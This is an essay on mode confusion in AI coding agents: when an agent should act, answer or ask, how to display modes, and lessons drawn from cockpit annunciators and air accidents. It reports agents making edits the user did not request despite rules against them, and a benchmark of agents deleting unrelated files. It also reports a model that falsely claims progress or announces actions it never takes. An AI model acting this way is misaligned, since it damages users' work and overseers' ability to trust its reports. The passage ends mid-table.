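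Anthropic's guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5* notes that the model occasionally takes actions nobody requested, such as drafting an email. As a remedy, the guide suggests that when users describe a problem, ask a question or think out loud without requesting a change, "the deliverable is your assessment", and Claude should report its findings and stop.

The standard prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, by contrast, tells the agent to deliver working code by default, make reasonable assumptions about missing details, and not end its turn by asking for clarification unless it is truly blocked. It makes exceptions for users who ask for a plan or a review, but not for questions in general. Read literally, one line requires every run to end in "a concrete edit or an explicit blocker plus a targeted question", so the agent could not simply explain why a function is slow.

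OpenAI's other guides are more flexible. The *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* includes a sample prompt that tells the model to ask only when the missing information would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk. *Using GPT-6.2* says that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait when the user's intent is unclear. For developers who find this too cautious, it includes prompts that tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and continue.

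| Default | What the agent does if the user's wish is unclear | Main error risked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, action block | Picks the likeliest useful action and proceeds | Unrequested action |
| Anthropic, information block | Researches and recommends | Withheld action |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | Assesses the problem and stops | Withheld action, if the question was an indirect request |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Assumes what it must and writes the code | Unrequested action |
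| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Asks if the answer or the risk depends on it | Either, if the agent misjudges the risk |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 | Makes a reversible assumption and states it | Unrequested action, usually easier to undo |

The defaults can also conflict. For unattended work, Anthropic's Fable 5 guide suggests reminding Claude to check its last paragraph before ending a turn and, if that paragraph is a plan, an analysis or a promise, to do the work now. If a developer combined this reminder with the instruction to stop after an assessment, the agent would have orders both to stop and to keep working whenever a user asked why something had broken.

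*One aspect of Cursor is absolutely broken*, a complaint on the forum of the AI code editor Cursor, describes an agent taking actions the user hadn't requested. The user reports having both project-level and global rules against edits without approval. In ask mode, the user asked the agent to assess some code that kept an app compatible with older material, adding that it seemed "hacky". The agent replied that it was removing the code and updating 230 lessons. Ask mode apparently blocked the edits, but the user still had no assessment. Another time, the user asked why a quiz app's score screen didn't appear when it should, and the agent began adding score tracking.

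The user considered these questions totally unambiguous. The first is debatable, since people who call code hacky often want it removed, but the user's rules should have resolved any ambiguity. When the user asked the agent to explain itself, the reply included "I assume you want a fix, even when you only asked a question." A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the cause, though this one fits what the user saw. Other forum members blamed the choice of model and said some models rarely make changes unasked. One had started including the word "reply" in prompts.

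The complaint is not unusual. *Wink* (2026), a study of misbehaviour in coding agents, has a category called "unrequested changes", which also covers edits to files unrelated to the task. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested the narrower problem of questions answered with actions. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each at a natural point, and had a language model play the user from there for up to three exchanges. In one test, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions, such as "why is this slow?", and never requested a change, so the agent should have done nothing beyond reading.

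The test covered three models: Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kimi K3 treated such questions as instructions about twice as often as the next worst model. No model showed any sign of suspecting an evaluation in any of the 300 conversations. However, Lim and Neo chose only sessions in which the agent had written all the code. The starting odds that a user wants a change are probably high in such sessions, so misreading a question as an instruction was more excusable than it would have been elsewhere.

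Training may partly explain why agents lean towards action. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) points out that coding benchmarks mainly reward agents for resolving issues and give no credit for leaving code alone when it needs no change. According to Lim and Neo, Moonshot has speculated that the "excessive proactiveness" of its Kimi K3 model comes from training on long tasks. OpenAI optimized its Codex prompt partly for "bias for action" on internal tests, but acknowledges that more clarification may be desirable in real use.

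### When to act, answer or ask

A fixed default treats likely and unlikely requests alike. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed a rule that takes that likelihood into account. His example was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and could offer to schedule a meeting. It estimated the probability that the user wanted this help, then compared the expected utility of acting, asking and doing nothing. Expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The comparison yields two probability thresholds. The program leaves the user alone below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

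For a coding agent that receives a question, the equivalent of doing nothing is to answer and leave the files alone. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants a change. The values below are invented for illustration, on a scale where 1 is the best outcome:

| The agent's choice | If the user wants a change | If the user wants only an answer | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the change | 1 | −4 | 5*p* − 4 |
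| Only answer | 0.3 | 1 | 1 − 0.7*p* |
| Ask first | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

An unwanted change scores −4 because the user has to find it, review it and reverse it, and may still lack an explanation. An answer to someone who wanted a change scores 0.3 because it may help a little and the user can still request the change. Asking leads to the right result either way, but takes some of the user's time.

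Answering and asking are equally good when 1 − 0.7*p* = 0.7, which gives *p* = 0.43. Acting and asking are equally good when 5*p* − 4 = 0.7, which gives *p* = 0.94. So the agent should answer when *p* is below 0.43, ask when it is between 0.43 and 0.94, and act when it is above 0.94. In the two imaginary sessions earlier, *p* was 0.14 and 0.5 after the "why" question, so the agent should answer in the first session and ask in the second.

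The upper threshold depends heavily on how bad an unwanted change would be. If its cost is *c*, and the other values stay the same, the agent should act only above (0.7 + *c*) / (1 + *c*):

| Unwanted change | Cost *c* | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| An edit the user can undo with one click | 1 | 0.85 |
| An edit the user has to find and reverse by hand | 4 | 0.94 |
| Deleting a database table that colleagues are using | 20 | 0.986 |

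An agent can act more freely when its changes are easy to undo, but perhaps less so than one might expect. Even if an unwanted change did no harm and scored 0, asking would still be better than acting for *p* up to 0.7, because acting on a wrong guess leaves the user without the answer they wanted.

The rule also helps in judging the developers' defaults. Suppose the user's intent is unclear, so that *p* is 0.5. With the values in the first table, acting is worth −1.5, answering 0.65 and asking 0.7. With one-click undo, acting rises to 0, which is still the worst of the three. An instruction to go ahead when intent is unclear therefore needs another justification, such as the risk of serious harm from a delay.

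Unattended work can provide that justification. Suppose the user has gone to bed, so a question would waste the whole night and is worth only 0.1. An answer to someone who wanted a change would be worth nothing until morning, and the user can undo any edit with one click. Asking is then never the best choice, and the agent should act above *p* = 0.67. Anthropic uses similar reasoning in its suggested reminder for autonomous work, telling Claude that the user isn't watching and that questions will block the work, so it should proceed with reversible actions that follow from the original request.

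*Interview Mode vs. Task Mode* proposes fixed thresholds for the agent's confidence that the user has a definite task in mind. Above 80%, the agent should carry out the task. Below 40%, it should start with one clarifying question. In between, it should tell the user that it is unsure. Fixed thresholds are easy to implement, but the same ones can't be right for both renaming a variable and deleting a table. With the other values used here, acting at 80% confidence makes sense only if the loss from an unwanted change is 0.5 or less.

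Horvitz's rule needs a reliable estimate of *p*, which a language model's confidence may not provide. If an agent is 95% sure that users want a change but is right only 80% of the time, following the rule will lead it to act when it should ask. With the values in the first table, acting would then be worth 0 on average, and asking 0.7. The utilities are uncertain too. An unwanted edit may bother a user who is preparing a release much more than one who is experimenting in a scratch folder. The agent has to infer this as well, and the state of the project may be better evidence than the user's tone.

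A developer probably wouldn't have the agent calculate any of this. The rule is more useful for checking whether a prompt makes the agent more cautious as the stakes rise. A sample prompt in Anthropic's general guide already does this. It encourages local, reversible actions such as editing files, but tells Claude to ask before it deletes files, overwrites shared history or posts anything that others can see. The prompt separates actions by how much harm they could do but doesn't account for how likely the user is to want them. An edit to a local file may still be a mistake if the user only asked a question.

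### Teaching agents to notice ambiguity

Baumann and colleagues found that coding agents rarely stop to ask for clarification, even though their longest turns last almost an hour. An agent can only ask at the right time if it recognizes that something is unclear, and researchers have found this surprisingly hard to achieve.

*Ambig-SWE* (2025) tests this with an underspecified version of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues for agents to resolve. It separately measures whether the agent detects missing information, asks a well-aimed question, and makes good use of the answer. The models struggled to tell underspecified instructions from well-specified ones. An agent that can't detect ambiguity won't know when to follow a prompt such as "ask if the request is ambiguous".

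*ClarEval* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite clear coding problems so that they lack a goal, leave out necessary constraints or use vague terms. The agent is instructed to ask clarifying questions if the request is ambiguous or lacks critical details. ClarEval can therefore measure how well an agent asks when reminded to, but it is weaker evidence of whether the agent would ask without a reminder, which real users seldom include.

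Asking more questions is not necessarily better. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies which missing information affects success in software tasks and which questions users are able to answer, then uses both to reward an agent during training. The agent questions a simulated user before it writes code. It is easy to overlook whether a user can answer a question. A user who doesn't know what a database index is can't usefully say whether to add one, but can say whether they want the agent to change anything.

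These three projects mostly concern missing details in a task that the user wants done. An agent could become good at asking which date format to use and still rewrite a file when the user only wanted an explanation. The ClarEval problems without a goal come closest to uncertainty about the mode, but even there the user has brought a coding task. To learn about modes, an agent would also need examples in which the best response is to change nothing, and pairs in which the same sentence is a question in one conversation and a request in another. The reward would have to penalize both taking actions the user didn't request and withholding ones the user did, or the agent could score well by always acting or always asking.

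Other research shows how much agents depend on explicit limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark of 500 scenarios in which an agent given a harmless task might do more than the user authorized, such as deleting unrelated files. Its roughly 7,500 runs covered four agent products and six underlying models. Each scenario has two versions, which differ only in whether they state what the user has consented to. Removing that statement raised the rate of unauthorized actions by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points on each model that the products shared.

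Users want some kind of action in all these scenarios, so the result measures how far an agent goes, not directly how it interprets questions. It suggests that agents judge the limits of a task much better when someone has written them down. A test whose prompts all include "don't change anything yet" would therefore probably make an agent look better at inferring modes than it is.

### What a question costs

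People usually object to clarifying questions because they slow the work down. Someone who writes "add a priority field and set existing rows to medium" has already made the decisions, and three questions about the field will feel like stalling. *Interview Mode vs. Task Mode* describes product teams that hear complaints about too many questions, change the prompt, and then hear complaints about agents that proceed without asking. An agent that asks about everything also gives its user less reason to read each question carefully.

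But acting on a wrong guess takes time too. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against its output in 45.7%, often with corrections or reports of failure. Clarifying questions would not have prevented all of this, since much of it may concern ordinary bugs, but users were clearly spending a good deal of effort on corrections. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) adds that the more work Claude does, the more gaps it finds in its instructions, and at each gap it has to guess what the user wants. A wrong guess about the kind of task can make all the later work useless.

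An agent has to weigh the interruption of asking a question against the harm the question might prevent. Asking before every renamed variable is a nuisance, but confirming the deletion of a customer table is worth a few seconds, even if the user nearly always says yes. Reversibility helps only if the user notices the change and can undo it cleanly. An email can't be recalled with version control, and even when a file can be restored, a colleague may already have built on the unwanted edit by the time anyone notices it.

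The agent can also reduce the delay its questions cause. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 guide describes a tool that lets the model ask for clarification and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. An agent could use it to ask whether the user wants a fix while it looks for the cause of the problem, which it needs to find either way. This works as long as the agent treats an unanswered question as still open, rather than as permission to make the fix.

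When the user has asked a question, it is often best to answer it and then offer the change. The agent explains that the function sends the same query hundreds of times, and adds, "I can change it to send one query if you'd like." Suppose this is worth 0.95 to a user who wanted only the answer, because the offer is a slight distraction, and 0.7 to one who wanted the change. Its expected utility is 0.95 − 0.25*p*, which is higher than the 0.7 for only asking what the user wants, unless the user is certain to want the change. With the original penalty of 4 for an unwanted change, answering and offering is the best choice from about *p* = 0.11 to *p* = 0.94.

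The programmer with the slow function would then have received the explanation at once and could have got the fix by replying with one more word. The approach doesn't work for "Tidy this up a bit", which contains no question to answer. There the agent has to judge how much tidying the user wants, and the user may learn more from a small, easily reversed edit than from a question.

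## Showing the current mode to the user and to the agent

An agent that misreads a request may still do no harm if the user spots the mistake in time. In the example of the slow function, a message such as "I'm going to rewrite this function" would have let the programmer object, provided it appeared early enough and the programmer saw it. Cockpit researchers know a good deal about both conditions, because airliners have a display devoted to modes and eye-tracking cameras can record whether pilots look at it. Coding agents add a further difficulty because they also rely on messages about their own mode, which can be missing or false.

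### The flight mode annunciator

The cockpit display is called the flight mode annunciator. It is a strip of short codes, usually at the top of the screen that shows a pilot the aircraft's speed, attitude and altitude. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, reproduces a generic version from NASA research, with one column for roll, which turns the aircraft, and one for pitch, which makes it climb or descend. Airliners typically have a further column for thrust. During a climb, the strip might look like this:

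| | Thrust | Roll | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged (green) | SPD | HDG | VS |
| Armed (white) | | NAV | ALTS |

An engaged mode is controlling the aircraft now, while an armed mode will take over when some condition occurs. Here the autopilot is holding a compass heading (HDG) and a constant rate of climb (VS), while the thrust system maintains the speed. When the aircraft reaches its programmed route, the autopilot will start to follow that route (NAV), and at the selected altitude it will level off (ALTS).

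According to Flight Safety Foundation guidance, a pilot should be able to answer three questions at any time: what did I tell the aircraft to do, is it doing that, and what did I plan for it to do next? A pilot who remembers the first answer can check the other two against the strip's two lines.

The second line matters because an armed mode may never engage. Aviation Today gives a possible example in the Korean Air Lines 747 that Soviet fighters shot down in 1983. The crew should have switched from a fixed heading to a programmed track across the Pacific. They may have selected the right mode, but that mode would engage only within 7.5 miles of the track, and the aircraft never got that close. If so, the crew probably assumed the mode had engaged as usual.

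When a mode changes, many aircraft displays draw a green box around the new mode's code for a few seconds. The US Federal Aviation Administration recommends a box, flashing or a similar cue when an armed mode engages, and suggests that the cue last about ten seconds. But a box can't draw attention to a code that has vanished. In the incident Rushby analysed, the only sign that the autopilot would not level off was the disappearance of the letters ALT.

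Pilots also have to learn the codes. A typical airliner has about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes, according to Rosenkrans. Aviation Today reports that researchers found 289 rules for transitions between vertical modes in the MD-11, and that the training material documented fewer than half of them. Some codes looked alike but led to very different flight paths. A pilot could therefore read the strip correctly and still not know what the aircraft was about to do.

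### One number for two modes

A display can also show a number without making clear what it means. On January 20, 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The A320's autopilot panel had the ambiguity Sarter and Woods described. It used the same window for flight path angle and vertical speed, where "−3.3" meant 3.3 degrees and "−33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet per minute on an approach that called for roughly 800.

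The Strasbourg accident was probably a mode error, but this was not proven. The French investigators established that the rate of descent was abnormal and that the crew did not correct it, but they did not determine the cause with certainty. They thought it fairly probable that the crew had confused the modes or entered a wrong value, and could not quite exclude a fault in the panel. Rosenkrans quotes a more definite summary of their report, in which the crew commanded the steep descent unintentionally "because they believed the vertical mode selected on the autopilot to be other" than the actual one. The ambiguous window was worth fixing in any case, and Airbus later made it show vertical speeds with all four digits.

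Coding tools can easily have the same problem. Many show a proposed edit as old and new lines of code in red and green. If the tool shows an edit it has already made in the same way, the user cannot tell from the colours whether the file has changed. Different headings would help but may not be enough, since the Strasbourg panel also had labels for its two modes. A safer design would make the two views look different even to someone who glances only at the code.

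### Whether pilots notice

Airlines often train pilots to notice every mode change and call it out, so that both pilots know about it. Two simulator studies tested how well this works.

The first study was by Randall Mumaw of Boeing, with Nadine Sarter, Christopher Wickens and others. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) examined whether monitoring breaks down because pilots scan their instruments poorly or because they don't know what to expect from the automation. Twenty airline pilots, half of them captains, flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The team recorded the pilots' eye movements and tested their understanding of the automation after the flight.

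A later NASA review gives the share of mode changes after which the pilot did not look at the annunciator within 20 seconds:

| Kind of mode change | Not looked at within 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| The pilot made it | 34% |
| The automation made it, and the pilot could expect it | 31% |
| The automation made it, and the pilot had less reason to expect it | 40% |

Even when pilots looked at the displayed mode, they often did not act on it. At one point, a change of cruising altitude put the autopilot in a mode that would not begin the descent by itself. Only four of the 20 pilots corrected this before the descent was due to start. Nine of the others had looked at the code for the wrong mode and done nothing.

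Three times during each flight, the researchers also displayed a mode code that was wrong for that phase, leaving it up for several minutes without changing the aircraft's behaviour. Pilots looked at the wrong code on 31 of these occasions, but a pilot called it out only once. NASA's reviewers suggest that the pilots either did not take in what they saw or did not understand the modes well enough to see the problem. The answer to Mumaw's question therefore seems to be both that pilots often failed to look and that they often learned little when they did.

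Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, reports that the pilots spent 2.5% of their time looking at the annunciator. Their glances at it were also short, averaging 0.4 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for the other instruments on the same screen. Attention to the annunciator varies between studies. In another simulator experiment that Sarter describes, at least one of the two pilots was looking at it for about 12% of the flight.

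In the second study, by Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker, six crews flew a Boeing 737 simulator from Amsterdam to London twice, with the pilots swapping roles. The 12 flights included 521 mode changes but only 146 callouts. Of the 418 changes with usable eye-tracking data, 40% were not followed by a look at the annunciator within 20 seconds. In 114 of the 146 callouts, the pilot announced the mode before looking at the annunciator.

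The two teams obtained similar numbers but interpreted them differently. Sarter and her colleagues saw failures of monitoring, which they considered a major contributor to breakdowns between pilots and automation. Björklund and colleagues concluded that crews track the autopilot in various ways and rely little on the annunciator. The early callouts fit Björklund's interpretation, because a pilot who has just pressed a button can name the mode it should produce. But such a callout confirms only which mode the pilot meant to select, while the annunciator is meant to show which mode is actually active.

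Eye tracking alone cannot show which of these interpretations is right. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* points out that people can look at something without understanding it, and can know about something without looking at it. For example, a pilot might notice the green box in peripheral vision or work out the mode from the aircraft's movements.

Other evidence suggests that many pilots did not know the mode. In an experiment that Sarter describes, researchers stopped five pilots six times during simulated flights and asked what their instruments had shown. The pilots remembered speed and altitude well. They could say that some mode was engaged, but often could not say which one. Rosenkrans mentions a 1995 experiment in which researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The annunciator showed each change normally,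 yet 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended flight path.

In *A Second Interview Excerpt*, a pilot describes being cleared to climb and making a selection that doesn't work in the current mode, and then "thirty seconds later I wonder why we're not climbing". The pilot looks at the annunciator only then, and so uses it mainly to explain a surprise that has already happened.

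An airline industry committee responded to such problems by recommending that pilots scan the annunciator deliberately, and not only after selecting a mode. NASA's reviewers doubt that such advice is enough. They conclude that nobody can stay focused on the flight path throughout a working day, and that urging pilots to stay vigilant will not work.

Users of coding agents are even less likely than pilots to watch a mode label. They have not been trained to, no second person is listening for them to call out the mode, and many start the agent and then turn to another window. They can also learn the mode from the agent's behaviour, as pilots do from the aircraft's movements, but this may be too late. A crew usually has some time to react when an aircraft begins to climb unexpectedly, but a user who notices that an agent has deleted a database table can no longer stop the deletion.

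### Signals for people who are looking elsewhere

*Talking senses about cockpit alerts* (2009), a reader's letter in AeroSafety World, describes a signal that pilots lost when screens replaced mechanical instruments. In older cockpits, a small flag flipped over when the mode changed, and its click caught the pilot's attention. No manual mentioned the click, and nobody seems to have designed it as a warning.

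That is only one pilot's recollection, but experiments support the idea. In 1986 Andrew Monk tested keypress sounds that varied with the computer's current mode. People who heard them made fewer mode errors. In 1999 Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter compared visual signals, vibrations and both together for announcing unexpected mode changes in a simulated cockpit. Pilots who felt vibrations, with or without visual signals, detected more of the changes and responded faster. The vibrations did not interfere with the pilots' visual tasks.

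Monk's sounds accompanied the user's actions, which suits a machine that does nothing until someone presses a key. Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton later used a foot pedal that users had to hold down, so that holding it down reminded them of the mode. For automation that acts by itself, it suits to signal the machine's changes, as Sklar and Sarter did with vibrations.

A coding agent needs one signal for the user's risky action and another for its own. The user's risky action is sending a message, so the mode should be visible where they send it, for example on a button that reads "Send, edits allowed" or "Send, read only". The agent's risky action is its first change after a period of only reading. A short sound or desktop notification at that moment could reach a user who is working in another window.

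Such signals have to be rare. If the agent makes a sound for every file it opens, the user will soon turn the sound off. Rosenkrans describes a flight on which an alert with a single purpose proved useful. A first officer was cleaning the autopilot panel with a wet wipe and accidentally switched off the mode that held the aircraft's altitude. Light turbulence hid the slow climb that followed. The crew noticed only when the altitude alert went off, 250 feet too high.

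That alert responded to the aircraft's altitude, so it would have worked whatever the cause of the climb. The equivalent for a coding agent is an alert triggered by a change to something important, such as a production database, whichever mode the user or the agent believed was active. This alert comes later than an announcement of the mode change, and if an action is irreversible, the alert has to come before it.

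### Four ways for an agent to show what it is doing

Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, list five things an agent needs to convey to its user: what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, whether there were side effects or changes to its environment, and whether it achieved the goal. The list draws on earlier research and the team's experience building agents. It describes what users need to know but does not test which display conveys it best.

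For mode confusion, the list doesn't separately cover what kind of task the agent thinks the user wants, or what made it switch from one kind to another. A user who reads "Editing orders.py" knows what the agent is doing, but not whether it considers the edit part of the request or a helpful extra.

Coding tools can show these things in several ways. The examples below are invented:

| Display | Current mode | Next action | Cause of a change |
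|---|---|---|---|
| Status-bar label: "Agent mode" | Shows the enforced mode but not the working mode | Shows only what the agent would be able to do | Not shown |
| Statement of intent: "You asked for a faster function, so I'll rewrite the query" | Shows the working mode, as the agent reports it | Shows the first substantial action | Shown, if the agent says how it read the request |
| Progress update: "Editing orders.py" | The user has to infer it | Not shown | Not shown |
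| Preview: "Next: run the tests" | The user has to infer it | Shown | Usually not shown |

**The status-bar label** is the closest equivalent to the top line of the annunciator and, like that line, informs only people who look at it. It would not have helped the programmer with the slow function, because it would have read "Agent mode" before, during and after the unwanted edit.

A mode label can be a plain description of what the system does. Rosenkrans reports on a Boeing proposal for a new autopilot that would show pilots what the aircraft will do, such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN", instead of modes whose rules they have to memorize. Similarly, "Can change files" is a better label than "Agent". But even a plain description of a capability can mislead. When Bansal and colleagues asked ChatGPT to plot a well-known dataset, it plotted simulated data instead. ChatGPT could browse the web, but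 its code could not reach the internet, so a label reading "Web access: on" would have been true but of little use.

A statement of intent is more useful for catching a misread request. Bansal and colleagues give the example of an agent that plans a business trip as a holiday, with scenic flights and a luxury resort far from the meeting. If the agent had begun with "I'll plan a relaxing break", the traveller could have corrected it before it booked anything.

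The agent's statement of what it will do has to be specific enough for the user to notice if the agent is in the wrong mode. "I'll take a look at the function" could introduce either an explanation or a rewrite, so the user can't tell the mode from it. The Strasbourg problem was the same ambiguity in numbers instead of words. "I'll find out why it's slow and won't change any files" rules out a rewrite, so a user who wanted one can say so immediately.

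A statement of intent must also come early enough for the user to notice it before the agent acts. Even in Björklund and colleagues' study, where pilots were supposed to call out every mode change, they looked at the annunciator within ten seconds in only 47% of cases. An agent can easily edit a file in that time. A statement of intent therefore works best when the agent has some harmless reading to do first, which gives the user time to see it. If the agent is ready to make a consequential change immediately, it should ask first, because stating the change and then making it is hardly better than saying nothing.

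Progress updates show what the agent is doing, but users can miss an important one when there are hundreds. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a user's social media accounts and reports every draft and scheduling change. Among dozens of routine notices, the user misses one saying that a post has moved to the day of a sensitive event, when it seems tone-deaf.

One solution is to make updates stand out only when the kind of activity changes. The tool could show searching and reading as a quiet list, then mark the first edit much as the annunciator draws a box around a new mode. Messages that the user must see also need a separate channel. Anthropic suggests giving Claude Fable 5 a tool that shows the user a message word for word while the agent keeps working. It warns that the model rarely uses this tool unless the system prompt says when to, so developers need to include those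 instructions as well.

A preview of the agent's next steps is like the annunciator's second line. Bansal and colleagues mention GitHub's Copilot Workspace, which showed users a plan and asked for explicit approval. They suggest giving more detail about steps that would surprise the user and less about those the user expects. Conditional steps deserve particular attention. If an agent intends to publish its changes as soon as the tests pass, publication is in effect an armed mode, and a preview that lists only "Next: run the tests" omits the step the user would most want to know about.

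None of these displays reliably shows the user what caused a mode change, although the harness often has that information. In the earlier Plan and Act example, the remark "Looks good so far" switched the agent to Act without the user's knowledge. A line reading "Editing is now on because you wrote 'Looks good so far'" would have exposed the misunderstanding immediately. It would also have taught the user something about how the tool works, which the label "Act mode" alone does not.

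The user may also want to know how sure the agent is about the current mode. Bansal and colleagues describe earlier research on a system that used smoothly changing colours to show its estimate of how well it and the user understood each other. A coding agent could do something similar when a message might be either a question or a request. However, the colour would be only as accurate as the agent's estimate, so an overconfident agent would show a reassuring colour even when it had misread the message.

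### Telling the agent which mode it is in

Pilots need an annunciator because they cannot see inside the autopilot. A language model has much the same problem with the harness. The model can identify the harness's current mode only if the mode is stated in the text it receives or can be inferred from the available tools and the results of using them.

In *Agent doesn't realize it's in Ask Mode*, a user of a February 2026 version of Cursor reports asking a question in Ask mode, which is read-only. The agent kept trying to write changes and got stuck. The user had to stop it, not knowing whether it would finish or how much it would charge in the meantime. The reply from Cursor called this a known issue with one model, Composer 1, which sometimes "doesn't realize it's in read-only mode" and can end up in a loop.

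*Agent in ask mode trying to make edits infinite loop* describes the same fault in the same model, and the user had already found that switching to another model solved it. Cursor's replies recommended switching models in both cases. They also suggested reminding the agent in the prompt that it was in Ask mode, but the first reply called this less reliable. These reports show that the failure exists, but not how common it is.

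Ask mode was on in these cases and apparently blocked the edits, so the enforced mode was correct, but the agent's working mode was wrong. The user's files were safe, but the user still had no answer. Blocking an action isn't enough if the agent doesn't learn why it failed. An error message such as "Edit failed" invites another attempt. A message such as "Ask mode is on, so no edit can succeed; answer the question instead" gives the agent a reason to stop and something else to do.

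An agent can also receive mode information that is clear but false. The previous section described a reminder that Anthropic suggests giving Claude for unattended work, which states that the user is not watching and cannot answer questions. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco describes finding almost the same text in the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while at the computer and able to answer.

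Milco had spent a week growing frustrated with an agent that went in directions nobody had approved. When Milco tried to find out why, the agent produced the paragraph. The text turned up in two places in the program's files. The program apparently adds it to the prompt only under certain settings, which Milco could not identify. Milco's setup was in manual mode, without particularly permissive settings.

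This is again one user's report. It is good evidence that the instruction was included in at least one attentive user's session, but weaker evidence that it caused the behaviour Milco disliked, because agents also take unrequested actions without it.

The instruction could plausibly have had that effect, though. In the earlier calculation with invented values, the threshold for making an easily reversible edit fell from 0.85 to 0.67 when the user was asleep. An agent that wrongly believes its user is away would therefore edit at a probability of 0.75, for example, when it should ask. Its reasoning could be otherwise sound, and making the model better at inferring intentions would not correct its false belief that the user is away.

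To remedy this, Milco wrote a standing instruction telling the agent that the user is watching in real time, that it should pause when the user's intention is ambiguous, and that "reversibility confers no mandate". This may well help, but the agent then receives contradictory statements about whether the user is watching and has to decide which to believe. Milco's statement will also be false whenever Milco leaves the agent running unattended, such as overnight.

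It would be better for the harness to report signs of the user's presence that it can observe. It may be able to detect whether the user has typed recently, whether the window is open and whether a scheduled job started the session. None of these proves that someone is paying attention, but "the user last typed 40 seconds ago" is at least true, and the agent can draw a sensible conclusion from it.

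More information doesn't always help the agent, either. Anthropic reports that in very long sessions, Claude Fable 5 may offer to stop and hand over its work, or cut the work short, most often when the harness shows it a countdown of how much more text it can process. Anthropic advises hiding the countdown where possible and otherwise adding the reassurance "You have ample context remaining". Developers should presumably include that reassurance only while it is true.

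### Why an agent's own account can be wrong

A user can ask an agent which mode it is in, but the model generates the reply and may get it wrong. A status label avoids this problem if the harness produces it from its own record of the permissions. If the harness has removed the editing tools, the label shows that they are unavailable, even if the model's reply says otherwise.

Anthropic's guide describes two ways in which Claude Fable 5's statements can fail to match its actions. Deep into a long session, the model occasionally writes something like "I'll now run X" and then ends its turn without running it, so the user believes work is under way when the agent has stopped. The model can also report progress that it has not made. In Anthropic's tests, an instruction to check every claim against an actual tool result nearly eliminated such false reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them.

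Milco's experience shows why the user needs such a record too. On a work account, Milco asked Claude whether its prompt contained the instruction about working autonomously, and Claude said no. That may have been true, since the program does not always add the text, but Milco could not tell from the answer alone. Milco got firmer evidence by searching the program's files, which few users would think of doing.

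An indicator drawn from the system's state can fail as well. It may be connected to the wrong thing and show, for example, a mode that the user has requested but the harness has not yet switched to. It can also be false, as in the 747 study, where researchers displayed modes that did not match the aircraft's behaviour. That study suggests that users may not notice a false indicator even when they look straight at it. A tester should therefore check that the label changes whenever the permissions change, including after a crash or a resumed session.

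Even a perfect indicator of this kind shows only the mode that the harness enforces. It can show that the agent is able to edit files, but not whether the agent has taken a question as a request to edit them. The agent's own statement of how it interpreted the message is usually the most direct evidence the user can get before the agent acts, and it is worth having even though it can be wrong.

The two sources should therefore look different on the screen. Suppose a label reads "Can change files", and beneath it the agent writes "I'll only explain the problem". Both are true, and the user can see from them that only the agent's intention protects the files. If the label reads "Read only", the user can rely on the restriction even if the agent changes its mind. If both messages appear in the same chat bubble and in the same style, the user can't tell which one describes an enforced restriction.

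After the agent's first action, the harness can show the user a record of what the agent has done, which is more reliable than the agent's promise about what it will do. The harness can count the files changed and list the commands run without asking the agent. If the agent says it has only been reading but the harness shows "3 files changed", the user should believe the count.

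## Deciding who may change the mode, and enforcing it

A designer also has to decide who or what may change the mode, because even a good display is little help when nobody is looking for a change. Indirect mode transitions, which nobody directly commands, are the hardest to keep track of. Users will probably remember pressing a button marked "Plan", but when they change the mode as a side effect of another action, they are thinking about that action and have no reason to check the mode. The side effect may also depend on an earlier setting, so that the same action changes the mode one time and not the next. An airliner crash in 2013 involved both problems.

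### How flight 214 lost its speed control

On July 6, 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. Three passengers died. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777, and the captain beside him was instructing for the first time. The weather was clear, but the radio signal that normally guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent themselves.

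The aviation writer James Albright reproduces long passages from the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, which give the sequence of events almost to the second. The pilots were too high, and the pilot flying wanted to descend faster. The autothrottle moves the levers that control engine thrust.

| Time | What the pilots did | What the autothrottle did |
|---|---|---|
| 11:23:57 | Selected a fixed rate of descent | Entered speed mode, which holds the chosen airspeed |
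| About 11:26 | Set 3,000 feet as the altitude to climb to if they abandoned the landing | Stayed in speed mode |
| 11:26:26 | Selected "flight level change" at about 1,550 feet | Entered thrust mode and added power to climb |
| 11:26:29 to 11:26:33 | Disconnected the autopilot and pulled the levers back to idle | Entered hold mode, which leaves the levers where they are |
| 11:26:43 | Switched off one of two flight directors, which display steering guidance | Stayed in hold mode |
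| 11:27:43 | Pushed the levers forward | Left hold mode about two seconds later |

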